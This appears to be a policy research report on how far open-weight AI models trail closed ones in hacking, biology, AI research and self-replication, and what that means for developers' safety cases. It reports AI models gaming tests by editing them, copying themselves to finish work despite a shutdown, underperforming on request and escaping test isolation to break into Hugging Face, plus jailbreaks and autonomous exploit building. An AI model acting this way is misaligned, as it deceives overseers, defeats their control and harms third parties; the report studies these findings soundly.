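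Code remembered from training may have inflated some of the scores on separate skills. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what someone has changed. In some runs this gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. In another test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Tests based on known flaws in public software could have the same problem. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on remembered code, so it is unclear whether memory makes the gap look smaller.

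### How many months behind is GLM-5.3?

Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag in hacking range from about four to seven months. AsiaOne reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. In October, Barry used a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

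These two estimates may differ less than they seem. GLM-5.3 was about two months old when Epoch AI published its figure. If Epoch AI counted back from October and the American government counted back from the model's release, both matched it to closed models from around April. Otherwise, the estimates most likely differ because they used different mixes of tests, since GLM-5.3 had no gap on CyberGym and a large one on ExploitBench.

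Comparisons with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, fit the shorter estimate. GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench is just below the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although scores from different testers can differ by a few points. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found that both models could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to AsiaOne. In July, it was still uncertain whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that closed models made in April. By these measures of exploit building, GLM-5.3 had nearly done so within about five months.

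The available figures don't settle whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than they are overall. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they are, while CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest the reverse. But Epoch AI's overall lag for early 2026 was four months by its lenient rule and six by its stricter rule, and six months is about the same as the lag in hacking. The overall and hacking figures also cover different models and periods. To settle the question, someone would need to measure both lags for the same model by the same rule.

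### Turning Firefox fixes into attacks

Software developers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In that interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. Most attackers used to lack the time or expertise to do this before the update arrived.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could build such exploits without human help. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, they gave the model the information that was public at the version's release and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

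This work was long and had many parts that depended on each other. In one attempt, the model found a promising flaw in the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. It then diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that didn't work and added further stages until the attack succeeded. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. An open-weight model can therefore sustain many hours of connected work, at least when it can check its progress by running the attack. The model is unlikely to have succeeded by memorizing the fixes, because they were almost certainly newer than its training data.

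The price of about $1,000 per version excludes most of the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and experiments to build a realistic test environment, or more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal group starting from nothing might pay something like the larger sum at first, but once it had a working setup, each new version would cost about $1,000.

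The team spent about $100,000 more trying the same approach against Google Chrome, but it failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. Mozilla fixed the second Firefox flaw on 27 October, after the researchers reported it, which should make further attacks of this kind harder.

Anthropic had published its own study of Firefox fixes in June. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave six Claude models 18 fixes, and Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them. The study differs from Epoch AI's in several ways:

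| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine, run separately | the full browser |
| Starting point | one chosen fix, handed to the model | all public information at release |
| Limit | 3 million tokens per trial | 48 hours per attempt |
| Unit of success | an exploit for that fix | any working attack on that version |
| Result | 8 of 18 fixes (Mythos Preview) | 6 of 6 versions (GLM-5.3) |

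The studies can't rank GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview because their tasks differed. GLM-5.3 had a perfect record, but it could choose whichever fix was easiest to exploit, while Mythos Preview had to attempt each one it was given. However, GLM-5.3 had to get past the protections of a complete browser, while Mythos Preview attacked a separate engine without them. Together, the studies show that models anyone can download now do work that Anthropic considered remarkable in a restricted model a few months earlier.

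Anthropic's study also cleanly compares early and late stages, although all its models are closed. Xiao and colleagues first asked each model to trigger the flaw and crash the program, and then to turn the crash into a working exploit. They repeated this on 21 flaws in Windows, for which the models had no source code.

| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits (of 18) | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits (of 21) |
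|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

On Firefox, Mythos Preview's odds of success were about twice those of Opus 4.8 for crashes and more than six times for exploits. The gap also widened on Windows, where Opus 4.8 came close to a working exploit several times but never combined the parts into one. A gap can therefore widen towards the end of an attack even between two models from the same closed developer, when one is generally better at hacking. The same pattern between closed and open-weight models doesn't require any special weakness in the open-weight ones.

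### What refusal tests miss

An attacker also needs a model that cooperates, and single-turn and agent tests can give very different results on this. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests about hacking, one at a time. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known trick for getting around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which could run for up to 300 turns.

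CAISI attributes the difference to how the tasks were framed. The single requests stated a harmful purpose, while exploit development can also be legitimate defensive work. The number of turns therefore probably isn't the reason. But a reader who saw only the single-turn result would have greatly overestimated how well GLM-5.2 was protected against the kind of work that matters most to an attacker.

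Later models were no more restrictive. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the joint assessors, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attacks. Ament and colleagues presented their Firefox work as a security exercise. The model didn't refuse, and no company hosting it objected. Fasano and colleagues reported that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple methods defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its finding about GLM-5.3 matches what the other testers saw.

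### Open-weight models in real attacks

There is much less public evidence from real attacks with open-weight models than from tests. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at GuidePoint Security said that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing in June 2026 how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help. These discussions show interest in using the model, but they don't show that any attack succeeded.

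Axios reports a more direct case from that summer, when researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent's software can be open source even if the model it runs is closed, so this doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight model.

Known cases probably understate how often attackers use open models. A company that sells access to a closed model can see suspicious activity in its records, ban the customer and publish the case. Nobody keeps such records for a model that runs on an attacker's own server, and the victim usually sees only the results.

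One of the best-documented practical uses of these models is defensive. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on leading American models blocked the work. Z.ai also says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over a thousand of them of high or critical severity, including some in the Linux kernel. The count is the company's own, but it suggests that the models are useful on real software as well as on benchmarks.

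### How capable does an attacker need to be?

The lag measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but whether an attack succeeds depends on the target. The UK AISI / CAISI assessment concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. It reached that level even though it completed an average of 11.5 fewer steps than the best closed models.

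If each model made one attempt on each of 50 networks as weak as The Last Ones, and its completion rate stayed the same, Kimi K3 would succeed about 5 times and the best closed models 30 to 35 times. The closed models would do far more damage, but that would not reduce the harm to the five or so networks that Kimi K3 compromised.

Real networks differ from the range in ways that would lower both figures. The Last Ones has no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Attackers on a real network would also have to get inside first, and might not find a route to their goal. These obstacles could hurt the weaker model more, since a model that needs many attempts at each step has more chances to be noticed. No published test has compared open-weight and closed models on networks with active defenders.

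Progress over time is easier to see. In OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Within a year, an open-weight model had completed a 32-step attack on a different network without help.

The lag still matters in practice for attacks on well-defended software. Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 Chrome flaws, while the best closed models did so on about half. GLM-5.3 also failed against Chrome in Epoch AI's experiments. The lag may not protect such software for long. Ament and colleagues expected that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, and Moonshot published that model's weights less than a week later.

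## Do other dangerous capabilities depend on long autonomous work?

An attacker with no hacking skills needs a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind closed models at this, instead of about four. Biological and chemical harms depend less on what a model can do alone, because a person has to do the physical work and can ask for help one question at a time. Automated AI research and self-replication depend on it the most, because the model has to work for a long time with little or no human help.

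### When a person does the work

Errors can also compound when a person is in charge, but the person may catch some of them. Suppose a project depends on 20 answers, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A closed model gets 95% of the answers right and an open-weight model gets 90%. If the user catches no mistakes, the project succeeds 36% of the time with the closed model and 12% with the open one. If the user catches nine in ten, it succeeds 90% and 82% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 24 points to 9.

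A user who knows the field can therefore get nearly as much from the weaker model as from the stronger one, but a novice may not. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

### Knowledge of biology and chemistry

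*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) compared the open-weight Kimi K2.5 with the closed models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on dual-use abilities, which help both legitimate research and weapons development. It found that Kimi K2.5 was about as capable as both and refused fewer requests.

GLM-5.2's small gaps on CAISI's two science tests suggest the same thing, since both tests include biology and chemistry, though neither focuses on dangerous subjects.

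The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer, with questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in early 2025, scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, gives newer results for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own model, Beam. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 50.5%.

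Those scores cover only the 107 questions without images, so they aren't strictly comparable with o3's. But experts did about equally well on the smaller set (21.1%), so it probably isn't much easier, at least for people. Open-weight models therefore seem to have passed o3's level within about a year of its release. We can't infer the current lag from this, because closed models have also improved since then and Reflection AI tested none of them.

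Even small models do well on questions of this kind. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%. The reference score was 31%, which is above the median for experts answering questions in their own fields. One of the models, Muse Glimmer, fits on a single gaming graphics card. An open-weight model built for programming also roughly matched human experts on both tests, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The difference between a home computer and a data centre may therefore matter much less for answering short questions than for agent work.

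There is less evidence on chemistry. On a public multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, the same 13 models scored between 59% and 78%, with GLM-5.3 first. Guessing would give 25%. The test excludes the most sensitive information. The comparison also includes no closed models, so it can't show a gap between closed and open models.

Some biological work on a computer does require many steps, and the knowledge tests predicted performance on it poorly. Beam came first on the pathogen questions but eleventh on each of two agentic design tasks. On the first task, it succeeded in 82% of its completed attempts, while three other models succeeded in all of theirs. On the second, which a jury of AI models graded, it averaged 28% and Kimi K3 averaged 46%.

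Retries closed much of the gap between the models, so a user willing to retry and able to recognize a good result would have found them closer together than their average scores suggest. With three attempts at each problem, Beam and ten other models solved every problem in the first task at least once. Beam's best attempts at the second task averaged 52%, which put it fifth. Each task had only ten problems, so the exact ranks mean little.

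### Willingness to answer

A model can refuse to answer a question that it is able to answer. CAISI gave models a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

These results measure how willing the models were to answer. A detailed but wrong answer would count as compliance, so GLM-5.2's higher compliance rate doesn't mean it knows more biology. CAISI also tested the American models with their developers' outer safeguards switched on and the Chinese models without any, as someone running the weights would use them. Part of the difference may therefore come from filters around the closed models rather than from how developers trained the models.

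Open-weight models also differ greatly in how often they refuse dangerous requests. Reflection AI gave 13 models 398 high-risk biological requests. Muse Glimmer refused 77%, Beam 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%, while none of the other ten refused more than 36%. Beam still answered 97% of a separate set of harmless questions. Training a model to refuse may stop a casual user, but someone who has the weights can undo it, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to stop refusing.

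Closed models have not always been well protected either. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), about 90% of participants using mid-2025 models reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Protection has since improved in some models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two models released six months apart. For some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around the newer model's safeguards as the older one's. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

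### Do high scores mean real help?

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from an eight-week randomized trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developers had switched off the models' safety filters. Participants worked without guidance on five harmless tasks that together resembled producing a virus.

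Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The same generation of models had already beaten specialists on virology questions, and test scores had led people to expect AI to help the novices much more than it did.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI did better on growing cells (69% against 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model fitted afterwards estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

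Novices struggled partly because they couldn't always tell when the AI was wrong. In one task, models frequently suggested incorrect materials, and people with AI were no more likely than those without it to request the right ones. Those who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

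AI helped far more with work on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours on difficult biology problems, some of which required programming. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Both studies used closed models from mid-2025, so a difference in model quality is unlikely to explain why AI helped so much more in this one.

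Writing a laboratory plan falls between answering questions and doing the work. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people using the internet alone. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% succeeded with AI, which is 2.7 times as many. The institute checked some AI-written plans in a real laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that the institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, so the disappointing result in the 153-person trial may not hold for every task.

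Only Reflection AI's small trial involved open-weight models. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero, although both models had far exceeded the expert reference scores on knowledge tests. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

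Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion and had no comparison group without AI. The average score may also be the wrong measure, since the worry is about the rare person who succeeds. One high score among ten people gives only a very rough idea of how often novices would succeed, just as one complete network attack in ten runs gave only a very rough idea of Kimi K3's success rate.

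People can probably get at least as much help from open-weight models today as participants in the 153-person trial got from closed ones. CAISI matched the overall ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to that of a closed model from December 2025, which is several months newer than most of the models in that trial. These trials don't measure how much more a closed model would help than an open-weight one.

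The delay between a release and a good trial is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for closed ones. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what the benchmarks indicate. The proposal assumes that release decisions are at least partly reversible. If a trial reveals a danger, the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall published weights.

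Even a large effect in a future trial wouldn't mean an equally large increase in risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in novices' success with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it allows for the many other obstacles between laboratory skill and an attack.

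### Automated AI research

A model can help with AI research without much autonomy, for example when a scientist asks it for an idea or a short program and checks the result. A model that replaces the scientist has to choose and run experiments, detect wrong results and change its plan, perhaps over weeks. The fear that AI could speed up its own development is mostly about models that could replace scientists.

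METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, tests part of this ability. METR used it in a June 2025 estimate that DeepSeek's models were roughly six months behind closed ones. That estimate also covers more general software tasks, so the lag in AI research alone could have been longer or shorter. The estimate is also too old to describe Kimi K3.1 Pro.

METR also looked for cheating and found that DeepSeek-R1-0528 attempted it in 15 of 1,048 runs, usually by writing an answer to fit the tests or by changing the tests despite instructions not to. None of these attempts earned full marks. A rate of 1.4% is low for a single task, but a long research project contains many experiments, and one faked result could introduce errors into all the work that follows. A supervisor who checks each answer is more likely to stop those errors from spreading.

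### Replication and sabotage

Self-replication depends even more on long autonomous work. A model would have to obtain computing power, copy its weights onto it and get the copy running without being stopped. UK AISI reported that success on its simplified tests of these skills rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The figures are for the best models of each period and don't measure how far behind open-weight models were. Open-weight models do remove one obstacle, because nobody needs to steal their weights.

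By December 2025, the institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. It did find that models could sometimes deliberately do badly on a test when told to, which could affect any score for a dangerous capability. METR warned that its 2025 evaluation could not rule this out.

Reflection AI tested whether open-weight models would take an opportunity to escape or weaken human control. It gave each model an ordinary job in 16 simulated scenarios and ran each scenario 20 times, with up to 60 turns per run. Beam never resisted a shutdown or undermined oversight. But it clearly broke the rules in about 30% of the valid runs that tested for unauthorized persistence. All of these violations came from one scenario, in which Beam learned that a shutdown would interrupt its job and began copying itself elsewhere so that the copy could finish. It usually acknowledged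 beforehand that this wasn't allowed.

These audits measure what a model tends to do, not whether it could succeed against real defences. But tendency and ability are hard to separate. Several other models never tried to copy themselves in that scenario because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would cut their work short. A weaker model can therefore look safer because it understands less, and its successor may behave worse without any change in its aims. The comparison included no closed models, so it can't show a gap between open and closed models in either willingness or ability.

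### Which tests matter for which harms?

When a person does the work and uses a model only to answer questions, a single-turn test measures the model's contribution to the harm more directly than an agent benchmark does. If an open-weight model answers almost as well as a closed one, its users lose little by choosing it, even if it is far worse at running a network attack alone. The small gap on single-turn tests is then real evidence about the risk, although the scores overstate how much either model would help a novice in a laboratory.

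This applies best to well-documented science. A team of experts trying to create something new would need help with original research, and closed models had a wide lead on the hardest mathematics problems, even when each problem had a single answer. The trials in biology so far have mostly tested novices on established procedures, so it is unclear whether closed models have a similar lead in original work there.

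Persuasion and fraud also involve a human at every turn, but that person is the target and may grow suspicious. Measuring these capabilities requires multi-turn tests that compare open and closed models on the same conversations. General conversation benchmarks are a poor substitute for such tests.

| Capability | Dependence on long autonomous work | Measured gap between open and closed models | Strength of evidence |
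|---|---|---|---|
| Answering biology and chemistry questions | low | small: similar dual-use ability for Kimi K2.5; odds 1.3 to 2.0 times as high for GPT-5.5 as for GLM-5.2 on general science | moderate for biology, weak for chemistry |
| Helping a novice in a laboratory | low for the model, though the person's work is long | no comparable data | moderate for closed models of mid-2025, very weak for open ones |
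| Biological design by an agent | moderate | no comparable data; open models differ widely | weak |
| Separate hacking tasks | moderate | about 4 months for GLM-5.2 | fairly strong |
| Complete cyberattacks | high, unless a skilled person directs them | almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 | moderate, from few test networks |
| Automated AI research | high | about 6 months in mid-2025, on a mix of tasks | weak and out of date |
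| Self-replication and sabotage | high | no comparable data | weak |
| Persuasion and fraud | low to moderate, over several turns | no comparable data | weak |

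## Can a safety case assume that dangerous capabilities stay with closed models?

When a developer decides whether a model is safe to release, it often assumes something about what other companies' models can do. If open-weight models can't yet do something dangerous, the developer can argue that controlling access to its own model keeps that ability away from criminals. If open-weight models can already do it, the developer can argue that one more release makes little difference. Both arguments depend on the size of the gap between closed and open models, so mismeasuring it makes one argument look too strong and the other too weak.

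### How a safety case is built

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI describes them as something to build towards, because each new level of AI ability adds complexity that makes it hard to produce arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

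A safety case starts with a claim about a system in a stated setting and breaks that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Suppose a developer wants to show that selling access to a model won't cause many more serious cyberattacks. It could argue that the model refuses to help attackers even when they try to trick it, that monitoring would catch them before they did much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists all three as possible claims. Evidence for the first might come from experts who spent weeks trying to get around the model's refusals.

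The developer controls its own refusals, monitoring and customer list, but not what other companies publish. If its safety case assumes that dangerous capabilities stay with closed models, another company can suddenly invalidate it by releasing an open model with those capabilities, even though the developer's own model and safeguards haven't changed.

### Three forms of the premise

The absolute form rules out the harm for as long as its steps hold:

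1. An attacker needs capability X to cause a certain severe harm.
2. Only closed models have X.
3. The developers' access controls keep attackers from using X.
4. So AI models don't make this harm much more likely.

The temporary form accepts that X will spread:

1. Attackers need X, and only closed models have it today.
2. Open-weight models will lack X for at least L months.
3. Defenders with access to closed models need D months to protect the likely targets, and D is shorter than L.
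4. So by the time anyone can download a model with X, it will do much less harm.

The marginal form turns the premise around:

1. Open-weight models can already do X.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse a new closed model for X could use an open-weight one instead.
3. So releasing the new model, or releasing it with weaker safeguards, adds little risk.

A developer would contradict itself by using both the absolute and marginal forms for the same capability at the same time, but it can use them for different capabilities. For example, it could treat attacks on weakly defended networks as already possible with open-weight models and attacks on up-to-date browsers as not yet possible with them.

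### What developers have written

Withholding a model protects the public only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. It gave access to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for strengthening cyber defences. But Anthropic expected its lead to be temporary, and wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

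OpenAI takes the same view. Its October 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes a "defender's window" in which AI gives defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Their open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), gives no figure for L or D.

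All three leading American developers include the marginal form in their own rules. OpenAI's framework says the company may lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with that capability and weaker safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition is easy to meet when the other model is open-weight, because almost any safeguard on a closed service protects more than one that users can remove.

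Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a looser clause, under which Google may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The clause doesn't specify how to establish that two models are similarly capable, so equal scores on a set of exam questions could be enough. Google doesn't consider other companies' models in the corresponding test for models that could speed up AI research.

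Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now allows it to justify going ahead partly on the grounds that doing so adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report.

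Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi summed up the marginal-risk argument as "you should see the other guy". The criticism is fair, but readers of a report with this acknowledgment would at least learn that the total risk was high.

These clauses may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Safeguards that expensive give any developer a commercial reason to conclude that its competitors' models are just as dangerous.

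### An understated gap cuts both ways

If single-turn tests understate the gap, the absolute and temporary forms are stronger than they look. GLM-5.2 was within five points of GPT-5.5 on all of CAISI's single-turn tests, and a policymaker who saw only those scores might have concluded that criminals could already download a model as capable as GPT-5.5. But on a complete simulated attack, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind the closed frontier, so defenders had more time than the single-turn scores suggested.

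The same error makes the marginal form look stronger than it is. Imagine that 100 criminals each attack one network as weak as The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Kimi K3 took over in one of ten runs. The two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten, or 65% on average. If those rates held, the criminals would succeed this often:

| Models the criminals can use | Successful attacks |
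|---|---|
| Kimi K3 only | 10 |
| Kimi K3, plus a closed model whose safeguards stop 95 of the 100 | 13 |
| Kimi K3, plus a closed model without safeguards | 65 |

In this example, the safeguards prevent 52 successful attacks. An evaluator who assumed that models with equal exam scores are equally capable agents would expect the same number in every row, and might conclude that the safeguards served no purpose. Once an open-weight model also succeeds 65% of the time, every row becomes 65 and the marginal argument is sound for this capability.

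Security experts made a version of this argument in June 2026 when calling for an end to export controls on Anthropic's Mythos-class models. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they considered several other models similarly capable, including China's Kimi 2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet. They were right about GPT-5.5, which scored higher than Mythos Preview on CAISI's hacking puzzles. The claim about open-weight models was premature, at least for building exploits, because a month later Kimi K3 still failed to achieve code execution in UK AISI / CAISI's test of Chrome flaws. The experts' more modest claim, that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, has held up well.

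Kimi K2.5 roughly matched leading closed models on short answers about biology, which makes the marginal form stronger and the absolute form weak in that area.

Even a correct marginal argument can mislead when many developers use it in turn. If each release adds 5% to the existing risk, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. But each release also raises the baseline for the next, so ten releases increase the risk by 63%. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI does this when it defines dangerous help with biology relative to the tools available in 2021.

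### Distance from the frontier or a fixed danger level?

Whether someone can cause a certain harm with an open-weight model depends on what that model can do, not on how far it trails the best closed one. Suppose an amateur can carry out a serious attack with any model that scores at least 100 on some scale. If the best open-weight model scores 90 and the best closed one 110, the absolute form of the premise holds. If the scores a year later are 130 and 190, it fails because the open-weight model has passed 100, even though the gap has tripled. Defenders can raise this threshold by improving their systems, but a better closed model raises it only if they use it.

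A lag in months therefore can't support a safety case until someone ties it to a particular level of capability. OpenAI's framework provides two for hacking. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if it can do this for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first Critical model.

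By these definitions, the absolute form has probably failed at the High level. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned fixes for six Firefox versions into working attacks, but it failed against Chrome, which suggests that it falls short of Critical. If a safety case doesn't specify the level, its claim that "advanced hacking" remains with closed models would be true for Critical but false for High.

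The absolute form also requires access controls to hold, and these can fail even when no user is malicious. During OpenAI's internal hacking tests, its models escaped the systems meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Step 3 would have to cover what closed models do inside the companies that build them, as well as what customers do with them.

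### Mythos Preview plus four, seven or ten months

The temporary form can be tested against later events. The table starts from 7 April 2026, when Mythos Preview was announced, because that model was one of the two behind that month's jump in hacking ability. To that date, the table adds the low and high ends of AISI's estimate for recent open-weight models (four and seven months) and the high end of its range for 2025 (ten months).

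| Assumed lag | Predicted date | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones once in ten runs, but had achieved no code execution on Chrome's flaws |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits and had attacked six versions of Firefox |
| 10 months | 7 February 2027 | still in the future |

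The four-month prediction was nearly right for building exploits. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in tests of this skill. Axios reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on a Friday in August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, it released the weights between 21 August and 11 September, four and a half to five months after Mythos Preview.

A planner who assumed a seven-month gap would have been about two months late, and one who assumed ten months about five months late. The most recent evidence in April was AISI's 2025 range of 6 to 10 months, which implied this capability would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027. GLM-5.3 arrived about a month before the earliest of those dates.

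A safety case that assumed open-weight models would need four months to match Mythos Preview at taking over a weakly defended network would have been wrong. Kimi K3's weights came out in late July, less than four months after Mythos Preview, even though only two models of any kind had completed The Last Ones by the end of April. But eight months after Mythos Preview, there is still no published case of an open-weight model successfully attacking a complete, up-to-date Chrome browser. The delay between closed and open models therefore depends on the capability.

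Whether defenders had enough time also depends on D, the time they need. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* illustrates the defender's window as the gap between the defences organizations have installed and what widely available models can do. By that definition, a closed model's lead gives protection only if its owner uses the model to find flaws, someone fixes them, and users install the fixes. Publishing a fix can help attackers before users install it, as GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks showed.

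D, the time defenders need, varies greatly. A browser maker can send an update to most of its users within days. OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to finding and fixing flaws in its own systems, with the urgency of a live incident. A water company may have no one to assign, and the August letter acknowledges that some systems can't be patched without disrupting essential services. If D is two weeks for the browser and two years for the water company, a five-month lag protects the browser but not the water company. Anthropic seems to have recognized that finding flaws is no longer the hardest part. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift the company's support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repaired software into use.

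### Why past lags may not predict the next one

Open-weight models quickly reproduced April's jump in exploit building, but AISI's warning against projecting its measured lags forward still applies to the next jump. A lag measured while the best closed models improve steadily is weak evidence of how hard a sudden advance will be to copy. Some advances depend on one idea that spreads fast, while others need expensive hardware or data that few companies have.

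An open-weight developer can also shorten the lag for one capability by concentrating on it, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. An average lag over many subjects would have given little warning of that model's progress. The lag could also grow if developers stop publishing their best models or governments prevent them from doing so. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. A safety case shouldn't count on either, because one developer willing to publish is enough to end the lag.

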